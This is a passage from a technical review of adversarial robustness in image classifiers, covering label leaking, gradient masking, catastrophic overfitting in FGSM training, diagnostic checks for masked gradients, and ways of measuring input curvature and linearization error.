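### Label leaking

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on FGSM examples from ImageNet and found that it classified FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 86.2% to 88.7% on FGSM images, depending on the perturbation budget.

They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and its single step is simple enough that the network can learn to recognise the label from the perturbation. They counted an image's label as leaked if the network classified the image correctly when the attack used the true label but incorrectly when the attack didn't. The effect vanished under one-step attacks that don't use the true label. It also vanished under iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are less predictable.

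Label leaking is evidence of nonlinearity. If the logits were linear, FGSM could never lower the loss, so when a network gains ten points of accuracy under FGSM, its logits almost certainly curve along the attack path.

Removing the correct label from the attack does not remove the masking, though. Kurakin and colleagues trained another Inception v3 on single steps towards the least likely class, which do not leak the correct label. The network classified about 74% of images correctly under that attack at every budget from 2/255 to 16/255, compared with 77.6% of clean images. When they repeated the step many times, accuracy fell to 29.1% at 2/255 and 1.5% at 16/255. A standard network scored 23.3% and 0.7%, so the training barely improved accuracy at the larger budget. Under the iterative attack that increases the loss on the correct class, the trained network did slightly worse than the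 standard one at every budget.

They also re-examined the 2014 maxout network. It leaked at most 79 labels out of 10,000 test images, far too few to explain its low error rate under FGSM.

### Random steps and transferred attacks

Tramèr and colleagues examined the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained towards the least likely class, along with an Inception ResNet v2 trained in the same way. They first compared the loss that one step reaches with the loss that an iterative attack reaches, on 1,000 random test images. On a standard Inception v3, one step reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on average. On the trained network, it reached 7%. (The paper's wording is "within 19%" of the optimum, but its conclusion only follows if the figure is the share reached.)

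The two attacks also perturbed the images in different directions. The cosine similarity between the one-step and many-step perturbations was 0.13 on the standard network and 0.02 on the network trained on one-step attacks. If both attacks change every pixel by the maximum amount, they move about 56% of the pixels in the same direction on the first network and 51% on the second, compared with 50% for random directions. Agreement was therefore already poor on the standard network at this large budget of 16/256.

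The loss near the clean image was steeper after training, with an average gradient length of 0.17 on the trained network and 0.10 on the standard one. The weak attack therefore can't be explained by a flat loss, which would have been less worrying. Tramèr and colleagues also plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice around individual images. One axis was the sign of the network's own gradient, and the other was an orthogonal direction taken from another network's gradient, along which attacks were known to transfer. The surface curved sharply close to the clean image, and the gradient there was a poor predictor of where the loss was high further out.

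If sharp curvature near the image is the problem, an attacker can step away from the image before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues first moved each pixel up or down at random by half of the budget, then took the gradient step. The table gives error rates at a budget of 16/256, with all gradient steps aimed at the least likely class.

| Attack | Inception v3, standard | Inception v3, one-step trained | Inception ResNet v2, standard | Inception ResNet v2, one-step trained |
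|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Random step, then one step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

The direct attack raises the trained Inception v3's error rate by less than five points over its clean error rate. Adding a random step first raises the error rate to 64.8%, even though only half of the budget is then left for the gradient step. This attack also causes more errors than two gradient steps, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this network's local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. The conclusion doesn't extend to the trained Inception ResNet v2, where two gradient steps caused more errors.

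The transferred attack also causes more errors than the direct one on both trained networks, whereas the direct attack causes far more on the standard networks. An attacker who can see a network's weights could use the transferred perturbation too, so a direct attack that does worse has missed a more damaging option. The worst of 20 transferred attacks raised the trained Inception v3's error rate to 40.8%, compared with 51.2% for the standard network, so the training did give some protection against transferred attacks.

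Masking also made the perturbations weaker. Inception v4 had an error rate of 39.2% on one-step examples made for the standard Inception v3, but 31.1% on those made for the version trained on one-step attacks. If that version had only learned to resist strong perturbations, its gradients would still have produced perturbations that were effective against other networks.

Smaller networks for MNIST behaved similarly at a perturbation budget of 0.3. One convolutional network trained on FGSM had an error rate of 3.7% under FGSM, 17.1% when a random step came first, and 29.3% under examples transferred from another network. A network with dropout on its input pixels was an exception. Its error rate was 11.6% under FGSM and 11.1% when a random step came first. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that randomly deleting pixels makes the training perturbations more varied and less predictable.

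Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem in these tests. A network trained this way correctly classified more than 90% of images perturbed by the training attack, but only 18.0% of images perturbed by 20-step PGD.

It helped more to take some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the trained network cannot influence. For Inception v3, the loss reached by one step rose from 7% of the iterative attack's loss to 13% or 18%, depending on how many other networks supplied examples. The worst error rate under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%. But direct attacks with many steps, or with a random first step, worked about as well as before, so the network was still not robust.

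### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter revived single-step adversarial training in 2020. They started FGSM from a uniformly random point within the perturbation budget and found that this method, which takes little compute, could produce networks that withstand PGD. They also identified catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly collapses partway through training while accuracy under FGSM stays high.

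The collapse in robustness is too abrupt to notice until it is over. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. In one epoch, accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5%. Pan then repeated the run, saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Someone monitoring only accuracy on clean images and under the training attack would have seen an improvement.

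The collapse also depends on the budget. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, compare ImageNet networks that started from standard weights and were then trained with FGSM for 15 epochs. Accuracy under 50-step PGD was 38.21% at a budget of 2/255, 25.86% at 4/255 and 0.08% at 6/255. Clean accuracy was almost the same at 4/255 and 6/255.

Kim, Lee and Lee (2020) found that a collapsed network correctly classifies images a full FGSM step away from the clean image but fails on smaller steps in the same direction. FGSM training uses only the full step, so it doesn't penalize errors at smaller ones.

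Suppose the margin along the FGSM path is 2 − 12t + 12t², where t = 1 is the full step. The margin is 2 at both ends, so FGSM appears to do nothing. Halfway along, it is −1, and the network misclassifies every image between t = 0.21 and t = 0.79. The tangent at the clean image gives a margin of −10 at the full step, where the true margin is 2. But it places the first error at t = 0.17, fairly close to the actual 0.21. Claim (c) can therefore fail at the full budget and still hold roughly at a fifth of it.

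A collapsed network can have errors that no step along this path would reveal. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, trained networks against one-step attacks that can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. One network classified 77.5% of clean images correctly and 90.4% of images under the one-step attack. Its lowest accuracy along the path was 69.1%, with the perturbation scaled to a fifth of its full size, but a strong sparse attack reduced its accuracy to zero. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the one-step attack had chosen the wrong pixels, rather than changing them by the wrong amount. Smaller steps are more informative with a max-norm budget, where every pixel can change.

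### Gradient alignment as a measurement

In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the collapse by measuring how much the gradient's direction varies within the perturbation budget. The measurement requires two gradients per image.

1. Compute the loss gradient g at the clean image x.
2. Draw a random perturbation η, with each entry uniform between −ε and ε, and compute the gradient g′ at x + η.
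3. Take the cosine similarity, g·g′ / (‖g‖ ‖g′‖), and average it over many images.

Gradient alignment is the average cosine similarity between the loss gradient at a clean image and the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy within the attack budget. It equals 1 if the loss is linear within that budget. "Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" reports that gradient alignment falls sharply when catastrophic overfitting sets in, so the gradient at the clean image then carries little information about the gradient a short distance away.

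The cosine does not depend on the gradient's length, so the softmax affects it less than it affects Sotoudeh and Thakur's 250% figure. With two classes and linear logits, the alignment stays at 1, but with more classes the softmax can also change the gradient's direction.

However, low alignment doesn't prove that the linear prediction fails. In the example where the gradient went from (1, 0) to (1, 2.5), the slope along the path didn't change, but the cosine is only 0.37. High alignment is not conclusive either, because a random point tests one typical direction, and an attack may reach parts of the box where the gradient is quite different.

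Pan used a related measure that follows the attacks more closely, the cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD. It fell from 0.82 to 0.00 between the checkpoints on either side of the collapse. Measurements every 50 batches showed that it had already fallen from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD collapsed. The one-step attack was therefore diverging from PGD while the network was still robust, which measurements taken once per epoch do not show.

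### Is nonlinearity the cause or a symptom?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued that FGSM training fails because the network becomes highly nonlinear within the perturbation budget. They reproduced the failure in a convolutional network with a single layer and a few filters, so it does not require a deep network. Kim, Lee and Lee give nonlinearity a similar role but attribute the failure to the fixed step size, which leaves points between the original input and the full-step perturbation untested. Under both accounts, a training procedure that keeps the gradient steady should prevent the failure.

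Tests of that prediction are hard to interpret. Penalizing misaligned gradients prevents the collapse in many settings, but *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all three of its runs with such a penalty collapsed at 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget. This would count against nonlinearity as the cause only if the gradients had stayed aligned, and the penalty may have been too weak to keep them aligned.

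#### Backdoor-like triggers

Zhao and colleagues propose a different cause, which is that FGSM perturbations come to act as weak backdoor triggers. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a pattern in the training data so that the network later responds to the pattern instead of the picture. In their account, the perturbations reveal the correct class and travel through a separate pathway in the network. This is close to label leaking but adds a proposed mechanism inside the weights.

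Their best evidence comes from interventions on ResNet-18 and a closely related network, trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One intervention added a penalty that pushes each image's FGSM direction away from the average for its class, which should erase any pattern shared within the class. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without the penalty finished with 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under ten-step PGD, and adding the penalty raised the PGD accuracy to 33.99%. They also found that collapsed networks have some unusually large weights, and that penalising these outliers kept training stable in all three runs.

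The descriptive evidence fits the account less well. If the perturbations carried a strong label for each class, they should differ clearly between classes, but Zhao and colleagues found that they overlap almost completely after the collapse. They take this to mean that the triggers are weak. They also found that perturbations within a class resembled one another less under FGSM training than under PGD training, and they concede that this does not show more consistent triggers. Their collapsed networks usually did no better on FGSM images than on clean ones. In their main comparison, only one of eight networks had higher test accuracy on FGSM images. The penalties may also work by making the attack or the weights more regular, which would prevent the collapse whether or not triggers cause it.

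#### Weight drift

To look for the cause in the weights, Pan compared the current weights with a running average of them. The averaged weights still had 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD after the accuracy of the current weights had collapsed. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD lost 69% to 77% of its value. FGSM training therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back once they have drifted.

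These measurements directly support the argument that Tramèr and colleagues made in 2017, because they show a robust solution and a masked one with nearly the same training loss and no barrier between them. They provide less evidence about why the weights move from the robust solution to the masked one. Pan's theory assumes that the weights drift randomly, without a persistent direction. But Pan also reports that in plain FGSM training, which these measurements used, the drift does have a persistent direction and eventually moves the average of the weights with it. Resetting the weights to their average did not fix plain FGSM training, although it worked for a modified method.

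Pan calls gradient masking the end state of the collapse, which makes nonlinearity a symptom. The timing is also consistent with nonlinearity being a cause. The two attack directions separated before robustness fell, so the loss was already becoming nonlinear during the drift, and this may have made the training attack too weak to stop the weights from drifting.

#### Concentrated gradients

Mehouachi and Jabari point to how the gradient is spread across its entries, which they measure with the participation ratio (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)², where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries and ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean length. For CIFAR-10, the ratio is 3,072 if all entries are equal in size and 30 if 30 entries are equal in size and the rest are zero. When no entry is exactly zero, the cosine between the gradient and its sign vector is the square root of (participation ratio / number of entries). If 30 entries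 of equal size dominate and the other 3,042 are tiny but nonzero, the cosine is about 0.1, and FGSM moves almost entirely along coordinates where the gradient is close to zero. Any curvature in those directions can then cancel the predicted increase in loss.

The participation ratio dropped sharply at the collapse in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Training with an attack that changes its norm when the gradient is concentrated avoided the collapse. Both findings fit the account, but the drop could equally be a consequence of the collapse rather than a cause.

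They also observed that training with a budget on Euclidean length stayed stable where max-norm training collapsed. However, the max-norm budget of 8/255 allowed perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, about 14 times the Euclidean budget of 32/255. Comparisons with intermediate norms have the same problem, because lowering the norm's exponent at a fixed ε also shortens the longest perturbation allowed. Some of the stability may therefore come from smaller perturbations rather than from a better match with the gradient's shape.

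These explanations are compatible. The loss can become curved only if the weights change, and a curved loss may produce both concentrated gradients and perturbations that the network recognises. The most direct evidence on cause and effect would come from an experiment that holds the gradient's direction fixed while letting the weights change, or the reverse.

### A procedure for finding masked gradients

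Athalye, Carlini and Wagner proposed several of the following checks in 2018. No check is reliable on its own, so a researcher should run them all on the same random sample of images, starting with the one that takes the least compute.

| Check | Fits useful gradients | Points to masking |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM against PGD | PGD does somewhat more damage | FGSM does little and PGD lowers accuracy to nearly zero |
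| FGSM with a tenth, two tenths and so on of the full step | Accuracy falls steadily as the step grows | Accuracy is lower at a partial step than at the full one |
| Random start before FGSM | The attack gets slightly weaker | The attack gets much stronger |
| Examples transferred from other networks | The direct attack does more damage | The transferred attack does more damage |
| Gradient-free attack | It finds almost nothing that PGD missed | It fools many images that withstood PGD |
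| Larger budgets | Accuracy falls to chance | Accuracy levels off or rises |
| Gradient alignment | Similar to that of a PGD-trained network | Near zero, or falling suddenly during training |

**FGSM against PGD.** Standard networks also have large gaps between FGSM and PGD accuracy, so a gap points to masking only when FGSM makes the network look robust. The PGD attack must also be strong. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD broke the network. Three such steps add up to 6/255, which is too little to reach the edge of the budget from the clean image. Ten steps can also be too few. Zhao and colleagues tested one collapsed network whose accuracy was 11.40% under ten steps, 3.74% under 50, and 0.08% under AutoAttack.

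Testing partial steps along the FGSM direction requires more evaluations of the network but no further gradients. Lower accuracy at a partial step than at the full step is hard to explain except by curvature along the path. Even if accuracy falls steadily as the step grows, the loss may curve in directions that FGSM doesn't take, as the sparse attacks illustrate.

**Random starts.** If a random first step makes the attack stronger, that is a sign of nonlinearity, but the size of the gain matters. The random step strengthened the attack by 6 to 10 points on standard ImageNet networks and by 38 points on the masked Inception v3.

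The source networks for transferred attacks should include standard networks with different architectures. A transferred attack that succeeds where the direct attack fails is strong evidence of gradient masking. Its failure is only weak evidence against masking, because many adversarial examples do not transfer even between standard networks.

Gradient-free attacks use only the network's outputs. AutoAttack includes one called Square, which changes random square patches of the input and keeps the changes that help the attack. On Pan's healthy networks, Square and another added attack lowered accuracy by at most 0.02 points, as expected if the gradients are useful. Methods that estimate the gradient from tiny changes in the input are less suitable because they reproduce the same misleading slope. Tramèr and colleagues suggested combining such estimates with a random first step.

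**Larger budgets.** True robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. Once the budget reaches half of the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image uniformly grey, so no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on ten balanced classes. If accuracy stays well above 10% at that budget, the attack is failing. Label leaking caused accuracy to rise even at ordinary budgets, from 86.2% under FGSM at 2/255 to 88.7% at 8/255. A network trained at one fixed budget should also be tested at smaller budgets, because Kurakin and colleagues found that such networks became robust only at the budget used in training.

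Gradient alignment is most useful when measured repeatedly during training and compared with the same network's earlier values, but it can still miss a failure. In one of Pan's collapsed runs, the cosine between the two attack directions was a healthy 0.854 on validation images and accuracy under PGD was 59.2%, yet AutoAttack lowered accuracy on test images to about 8%. Pan attributes this to memorisation of the validation images, which is puzzling because they were held out of training. Either way, the final check should use a separate test set. The linearization error, which depends on how many steps the training attack takes, is a stricter measure of the same local nonlinearity.

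Repeating FGSM and PGD on the difference between two logits shows whether the masking comes from curved logits or a saturated softmax. If PGD then succeeds and the traced logits are straight, the softmax caused the masking, which is therefore not evidence against the linear explanation. If FGSM still fails where PGD succeeds, the logits are curved.

### What masking means for the linear explanation

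The 2014 paper suggested that nonlinear effects could help networks resist attack. Collapsed networks show that nonlinearity is not enough, because they are strongly nonlinear along the FGSM direction and many-step attacks still fool them on nearly every image. In the two-pixel example, bending the loss even raised the worst case from 1.2 to 1.8.

This rules out the simple view that networks have adversarial examples only because they are too linear. It doesn't show that nonlinearity causes the errors of standard networks, since the strong curvature here results from training against FGSM. Directions that fool standard networks also still partly fool the masked one, even where its own gradient no longer reveals them. One-step examples made with a standard Inception v4 raised the masked Inception v3's error rate from 22.0% to 36.3%, while examples made with its own gradient caused barely any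 additional errors.

The dependence on budget favors a limited form of claim (c). On ImageNet, FGSM training gave real resistance to PGD at 2/255 and 4/255, so the single step must have found perturbations close enough to the worst ones to be useful for training. At 6/255, the same procedure gave an accuracy of only 0.08%. A linear approximation can therefore be good enough for training at one distance and fail completely at a distance 50% larger.

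## Measuring curvature and linearization error

Comparing attacks can show that a linear approximation of the loss fails, but usually not by how much. Input curvature and linearization error measure the size of the failure. Input curvature is how fast the input gradient changes near one point. The linearization error γ is the largest gap between the true loss and its first-order prediction within the perturbation budget. Curvature is relevant to claim (b), that the gradient stays nearly constant, and both measurements are relevant to claim (c), that the first-order prediction is good enough to find the error.

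### From second derivatives to an error in the loss

The input Hessian H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, with one entry for every pair of inputs. To see how it produces an error, follow the loss along the straight line from an image x to x + δ, where δ is a perturbation and t goes from 0 to 1. The slope at the start is g·δ, where g is the input gradient at x, and the second derivative at t is δᵀH(x + tδ)δ. Integrating twice gives

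loss(x + δ) = loss(x) + g·δ + ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀH(x + tδ)δ dt.

The first two terms on the right are the first-order prediction, so the integral is its error. If H is constant along the line, the error is ½δᵀHδ. If H varies, curvature near the clean image contributes more to the error, because an early change in slope affects more of the path.

If δ = su, where s is its length and u is a unit vector, the error becomes ½s²·uᵀHu, where uᵀHu is the curvature along u. A perturbation that changes every input value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74, so a curvature of 1 gives an error of about 1.5. That is large for a cross-entropy loss, which is 0.69 when the correct class has a probability of one half. Halving the perturbation budget divides the error by four but the first-order change by two, so the same loss looks twice as linear.

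The two-pixel loss from the attack comparison, d₁ + 0.2d₂ − d₁d₂, has a constant Hessian H with zeros on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. Its curvature is −1 in the direction where both pixels increase equally and +1 in the direction where one increases as much as the other decreases. The linearization error ½δᵀHδ is therefore −1 at (1, 1), where FGSM ends, and +1 at (1, −1), where PGD ends.

Much of the research on "the Hessian" of neural networks concerns the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, not the input. For example, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) tracked the weight Hessian during training in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* to explain how fast networks learn. Curvature in the weights doesn't determine curvature in the input. The function wx², for instance, is linear in the weight w but curved in the input x. In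 Pan's experiments on catastrophic overfitting, the training loss hardly changed between two sets of weights, yet PGD attacks fooled the network with only one of them.

### Estimating curvature without building the matrix

The Hessian has 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 23 billion for an ImageNet one. Researchers usually avoid building it because they can answer most questions using only its products with a few chosen vectors.

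The exact method computes the gradient g, then differentiates the scalar g·v with respect to the input, holding the vector v fixed. This gives the Hessian-vector product Hv and takes a small multiple of the computation needed for one gradient. The standard reference is Pearlmutter's *Fast exact multiplication by the Hessian* (1994), which *Deep Curvature Suite* (2019) cites.

Finite differences need only ordinary gradients. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, used the approximation

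Hv ≈ [g(x + hv) − g(x)] / h

with a finite step h. If v is the unit vector along an attack, then v·Hv is the curvature along that attack, and the measurement takes two gradients per image.

Power iteration finds the direction of greatest curvature.

1. Start with a random unit vector v.
2. Compute Hv by either method.
3. Divide the result by its length and use it as the new v.
4. Repeat until v stops changing, apart from its sign. Then v·Hv is the eigenvalue of H with the largest absolute value.

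Suppose H has eigenvalues 5, −4 and 1, and the starting vector contains equal parts of the three directions. Each round multiplies the parts by 5, −4 and 1. After ten rounds the second part is 11% of the first, and the estimate is 4.90. Convergence is slow when two eigenvalues have similar sizes. The method can also converge to a negative eigenvalue when the researcher wants the largest positive one. Adding a fixed multiple of v to every product solves this by shifting all the eigenvalues upwards.

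The sum of the squared eigenvalues is easier to estimate than any single eigenvalue, because it equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random vectors z with standard normal entries. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 100 such vectors. The square root of the sum is the Frobenius norm, which doesn't show whether the curvature is concentrated in a few directions that an attacker could use. A Hessian with one eigenvalue of 10 and 3,071 zeros has a Frobenius norm of 10, as does one whose eigenvalues are all 0.18. At a perturbation length of 1.74, the largest possible second-order error is 15 for the first and 0.27 for the second.

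### Why the step length matters for ReLU networks

The logits of a ReLU network are affine within each linear region, so their second derivatives there are zero. At the boundaries between regions, the second derivatives are undefined. The exact method therefore returns zero for the logits at almost every image, even if the gradient changes completely over the perturbation budget. A finite difference can detect this change, but its result depends on the step size.

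Suppose a logit's slope along a path starts at 1 and rises by 0.1 at each of 20 switching points, t = 0.02, 0.07, 0.12, ..., 0.97.

| Step h | Switching points crossed | Estimated curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 2.0 |

At t = 1, the tangent is too low by 1.01, close to the error of ½ × 2.0 = 1.0 predicted from the longest step. With the shortest step, the function looks perfectly linear. It therefore makes sense to use a step about as long as the perturbations under study, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defend finite differences for this reason. But they do not give the step length they used for their published eigenvalues, so these are hard to compare with anyone else's.

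Another option is to train the network with a smooth activation function. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas et al., 2022) uses softplus, ln(1 + e^(βx))/β, with β set to 1,000 to closely approximate ReLU. This still requires choosing a scale, but through β instead of h. The second derivative of this softplus is 250 at zero and almost vanishes once the unit's input is more than 0.01 from zero. The measured curvature is therefore very high close to a switching point and near zero elsewhere, and it may be a poor guide to how the loss changes over a whole perturbation.

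### The softmax's share of the curvature

Even perfectly linear logits can produce a curved loss, as in the earlier example where the margin falls steadily from 6 to −2. The Hessian of the cross-entropy makes the softmax's contribution explicit. Let p be the vector of predicted probabilities, let y have a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, let J have the logits' gradients as its columns, and let Hₖ be the Hessian of logit k. Then

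H = J(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jᵀ + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)Hₖ.

The first term comes from the softmax and would remain if we replaced every logit with its tangent. The second comes from the network's own curvature. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens et al., 2019) points out that the first term, which it calls the generalized Gauss–Newton matrix, often predicts the loss over longer distances better than the full Hessian.

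Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so the softmax term can't have a negative eigenvalue, and any negative curvature in the loss must come from the network. For a ReLU network, the exact method returns only the softmax term. The resulting "curvature of the loss" therefore includes none of the network's own bending, which is what would count against the linear explanation.

With two classes and a margin m, the formula reduces to

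H = p(1 − p)·∇m∇mᵀ − (1 − p)·Hₘ,

where p is now the probability of the correct class, ∇m is the margin's gradient and Hₘ is its Hessian. Take a linear classifier whose margin has a gradient of length 4. At an image with a margin of zero, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian is 0.25 × 16 = 4. At an image with a margin of 6, it is 0.04. The classifier is equally linear at both images, but the loss is a hundred times as curved at the first.

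### Normalised curvature

Raw curvature also grows with the size of the function. Doubling a loss doubles every entry of its Hessian without changing its shape. Since robust networks tend to have small gradients, they could have small Hessians for that reason alone. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide one by the other. Their normalised curvature is

C = ‖H‖ / (‖g‖ + a small constant),

where ‖H‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the loss Hessian and ‖g‖ is the Euclidean length of the gradient.

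The ratio C bears on claim (c) because it relates the linearization error to the first-order change. Over a perturbation of length s, the first-order change is at most s‖g‖. If the Hessian is constant, the second-order error is at most ½s²‖H‖. Dividing the second bound by the first gives ½sC. The error can therefore match the first-order change once C reaches 1.15 for s = 1.74, or 20 for s = 0.1.

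Srinivas and colleagues compared standard networks with networks they trained adversarially, using three PGD steps and perturbations of Euclidean norm at most 0.1. The table shows averages over test images. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Network | Dataset | ‖H‖, standard | ‖H‖, robust | C, standard | C, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 6,062 | 501 | 271 | 64 |
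| VGG-11 | CIFAR-100 | 1,482 | 167 | 86 | 27 |
| ResNet-18 | SVHN | 204 | 23 | 78 | 24 |
| VGG-11 | SVHN | 158 | 28 | 54 | 24 |

Adversarial training reduced the raw Hessian norm by a factor of 6 to 12, but normalised curvature by a factor of only 2 to 4. Smaller gradients therefore account for part of the drop in the Hessian norm, but the robust networks are also more linear relative to their slope.

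At a length of 0.1, ½sC is between 1.2 and 3.2 for the robust networks and 13.5 for the standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. These values are worst cases over all directions, and they assume that the curvature at the image persists over the whole distance, which is unlikely with an activation as sharp as softplus at β = 1,000. The comparison between networks is therefore more reliable than the absolute values, which would mean, if taken at face value, that none of the losses is nearly linear. All of the networks are convolutional, and Srinivas and colleagues left out self-attention layers, which transformers depend on.

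Normalising also makes curvature measurements more comparable between training and test images. For the standard ResNet-18, Srinivas and colleagues found that gradients and Hessians were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, while C differed by only 2.5%. They did not explain this, but the two-class formula suggests a reason. The loss gradient is −(1 − p)∇m, and both terms of the Hessian also contain the factor 1 − p, which cancels in the ratio. A network is usually more confident on its training images, which makes 1 − p small and shrinks both the gradient and the Hessian.

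The softmax still contributes to the curvature after dividing by the gradient. For a linear two-class classifier, C equals p times the length of the margin's gradient, so a steep linear classifier has a high normalised curvature even though its logits have zero curvature. This contradicts a remark in an appendix by Srinivas and colleagues that the loss's normalised curvature is always below that of the logits. Applying the formula to the difference between two logits instead tests the linearity of the network itself.

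### Curvature before and after adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured how adversarial training changes the full set of eigenvalues. They took trained ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and trained them further on adversarial examples made with DeepFool, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. Starting from trained networks helps isolate the effect of the adversarial examples. They then computed all 3,072 eigenvalues at each of 100 random test images and averaged them.

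Before the extra training, a few eigenvalues were large and most were close to zero, so the loss curved strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest. Afterwards, the large eigenvalues were much smaller. The same network also showed a smaller gap in accuracy between one-step and many-step attacks on CIFAR-10, which is an independent test of linearity. At a budget of 4/255, the original network classified 38.0% of images correctly under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. The further-trained network classified 61.0% correctly under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD.

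That network is harder to fool, but an attacker no longer needs many steps to do nearly as well as possible. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this combination "somewhat paradoxical". They also find it surprising that lower curvature helps, since earlier work had blamed linearity for the errors. Linearity and robustness are compatible because a straight loss rises little when its slope is small. In measurements by Srinivas and colleagues, adversarial training reduced the slope as well, cutting the average gradient length for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from 19.7 to 8.0.

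#### High curvature along the gradient

An attack follows the gradient, so curvature in that direction matters more than curvature elsewhere. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the absolute cosine between the gradient and the Hessian eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue across 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The average was 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after. For two random directions, it would be about 0.02.

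The top eigenvalue's contribution to the curvature along the gradient is the eigenvalue times the squared cosine between the gradient and the top eigenvector. This is about 18% of the eigenvalue at a cosine of 0.43 and 81% at 0.90. A random direction usually has little overlap with the few curved directions, which helps explain why networks look so linear along random directions.

The rise to 0.90 may also mean that little of the network's own curvature was left. With two classes and linear logits, the loss Hessian has a single nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector is parallel to the gradient, so the cosine is 1. The cosine would therefore move towards 1 as the logits became nearly linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not separate the part of the Hessian due to the loss from the part due to the network's curvature, so this remains a guess.

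#### Bounds on the smallest adversarial perturbation

To connect curvature with robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues assumed two classes and a loss that is exactly quadratic around the image. The network misclassifies the image once the loss rises by c. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, assumed nonnegative, and let u be its unit eigenvector.

Over a distance a, the loss can rise by at most ‖g‖a + ½νa². No perturbation shorter than the distance at which this equals c can succeed, which gives a lower bound. Moving along u, in whichever direction raises the loss, produces a rise of |g·u|a + ½νa². The distance at which that equals c is an upper bound. Solving both equations bounds the length r of the smallest adversarial perturbation:

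(‖g‖/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ r ≤ (|g·u|/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/(g·u)²) − 1).

With the paper's example values (c = 1, ‖g‖ = 1 and g·u = 0.5), the bounds change with curvature as follows.

| Largest eigenvalue ν | Lower bound on r | Upper bound on r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

If the starting loss and gradient stay fixed, higher curvature shortens the distance to the nearest misclassified input. The bounds are equal when the gradient points along u. After adversarial training, the cosine between the gradient and u is 0.90, so the bounds are fairly tight.

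The weak point is the quadratic assumption, which can fail even for a linear classifier. For the one whose margin has a gradient of length 4, the nearest error to an image with a margin of 6 is at a distance of 6/4 = 1.5. At this image, ‖g‖ is 0.0099, ν is 0.039 and c is 0.69. Because the gradient is parallel to u, both bounds equal 5.7, so the true distance is only about a quarter of the supposed lower bound. The loss is almost flat near a confidently classified image, and the quadratic approximation misses how steeply it rises further out. The theorem shows how curvature would matter if the assumption held, but its bounds are not guaranteed to hold for real networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tested the link between curvature and robustness by penalizing curvature during training, which is stronger evidence than the bounds.

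### Curvature of the decision boundary

Curvature can also refer to the shape of the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes have equal logits. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, defined F as the logit of the image's class minus the logit of a neighbouring class, so that the boundary is where F = 0. They found the boundary point z nearest to the image and, for a direction v along the boundary, computed

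κ = vᵀH_F v / (‖v‖²·‖∇F‖),

where H_F is the Hessian of F at z. A κ of 0.2 means that the boundary bends like a circle of radius 5. At a distance of 1 from z, it has moved away from its tangent plane by about 0.1.

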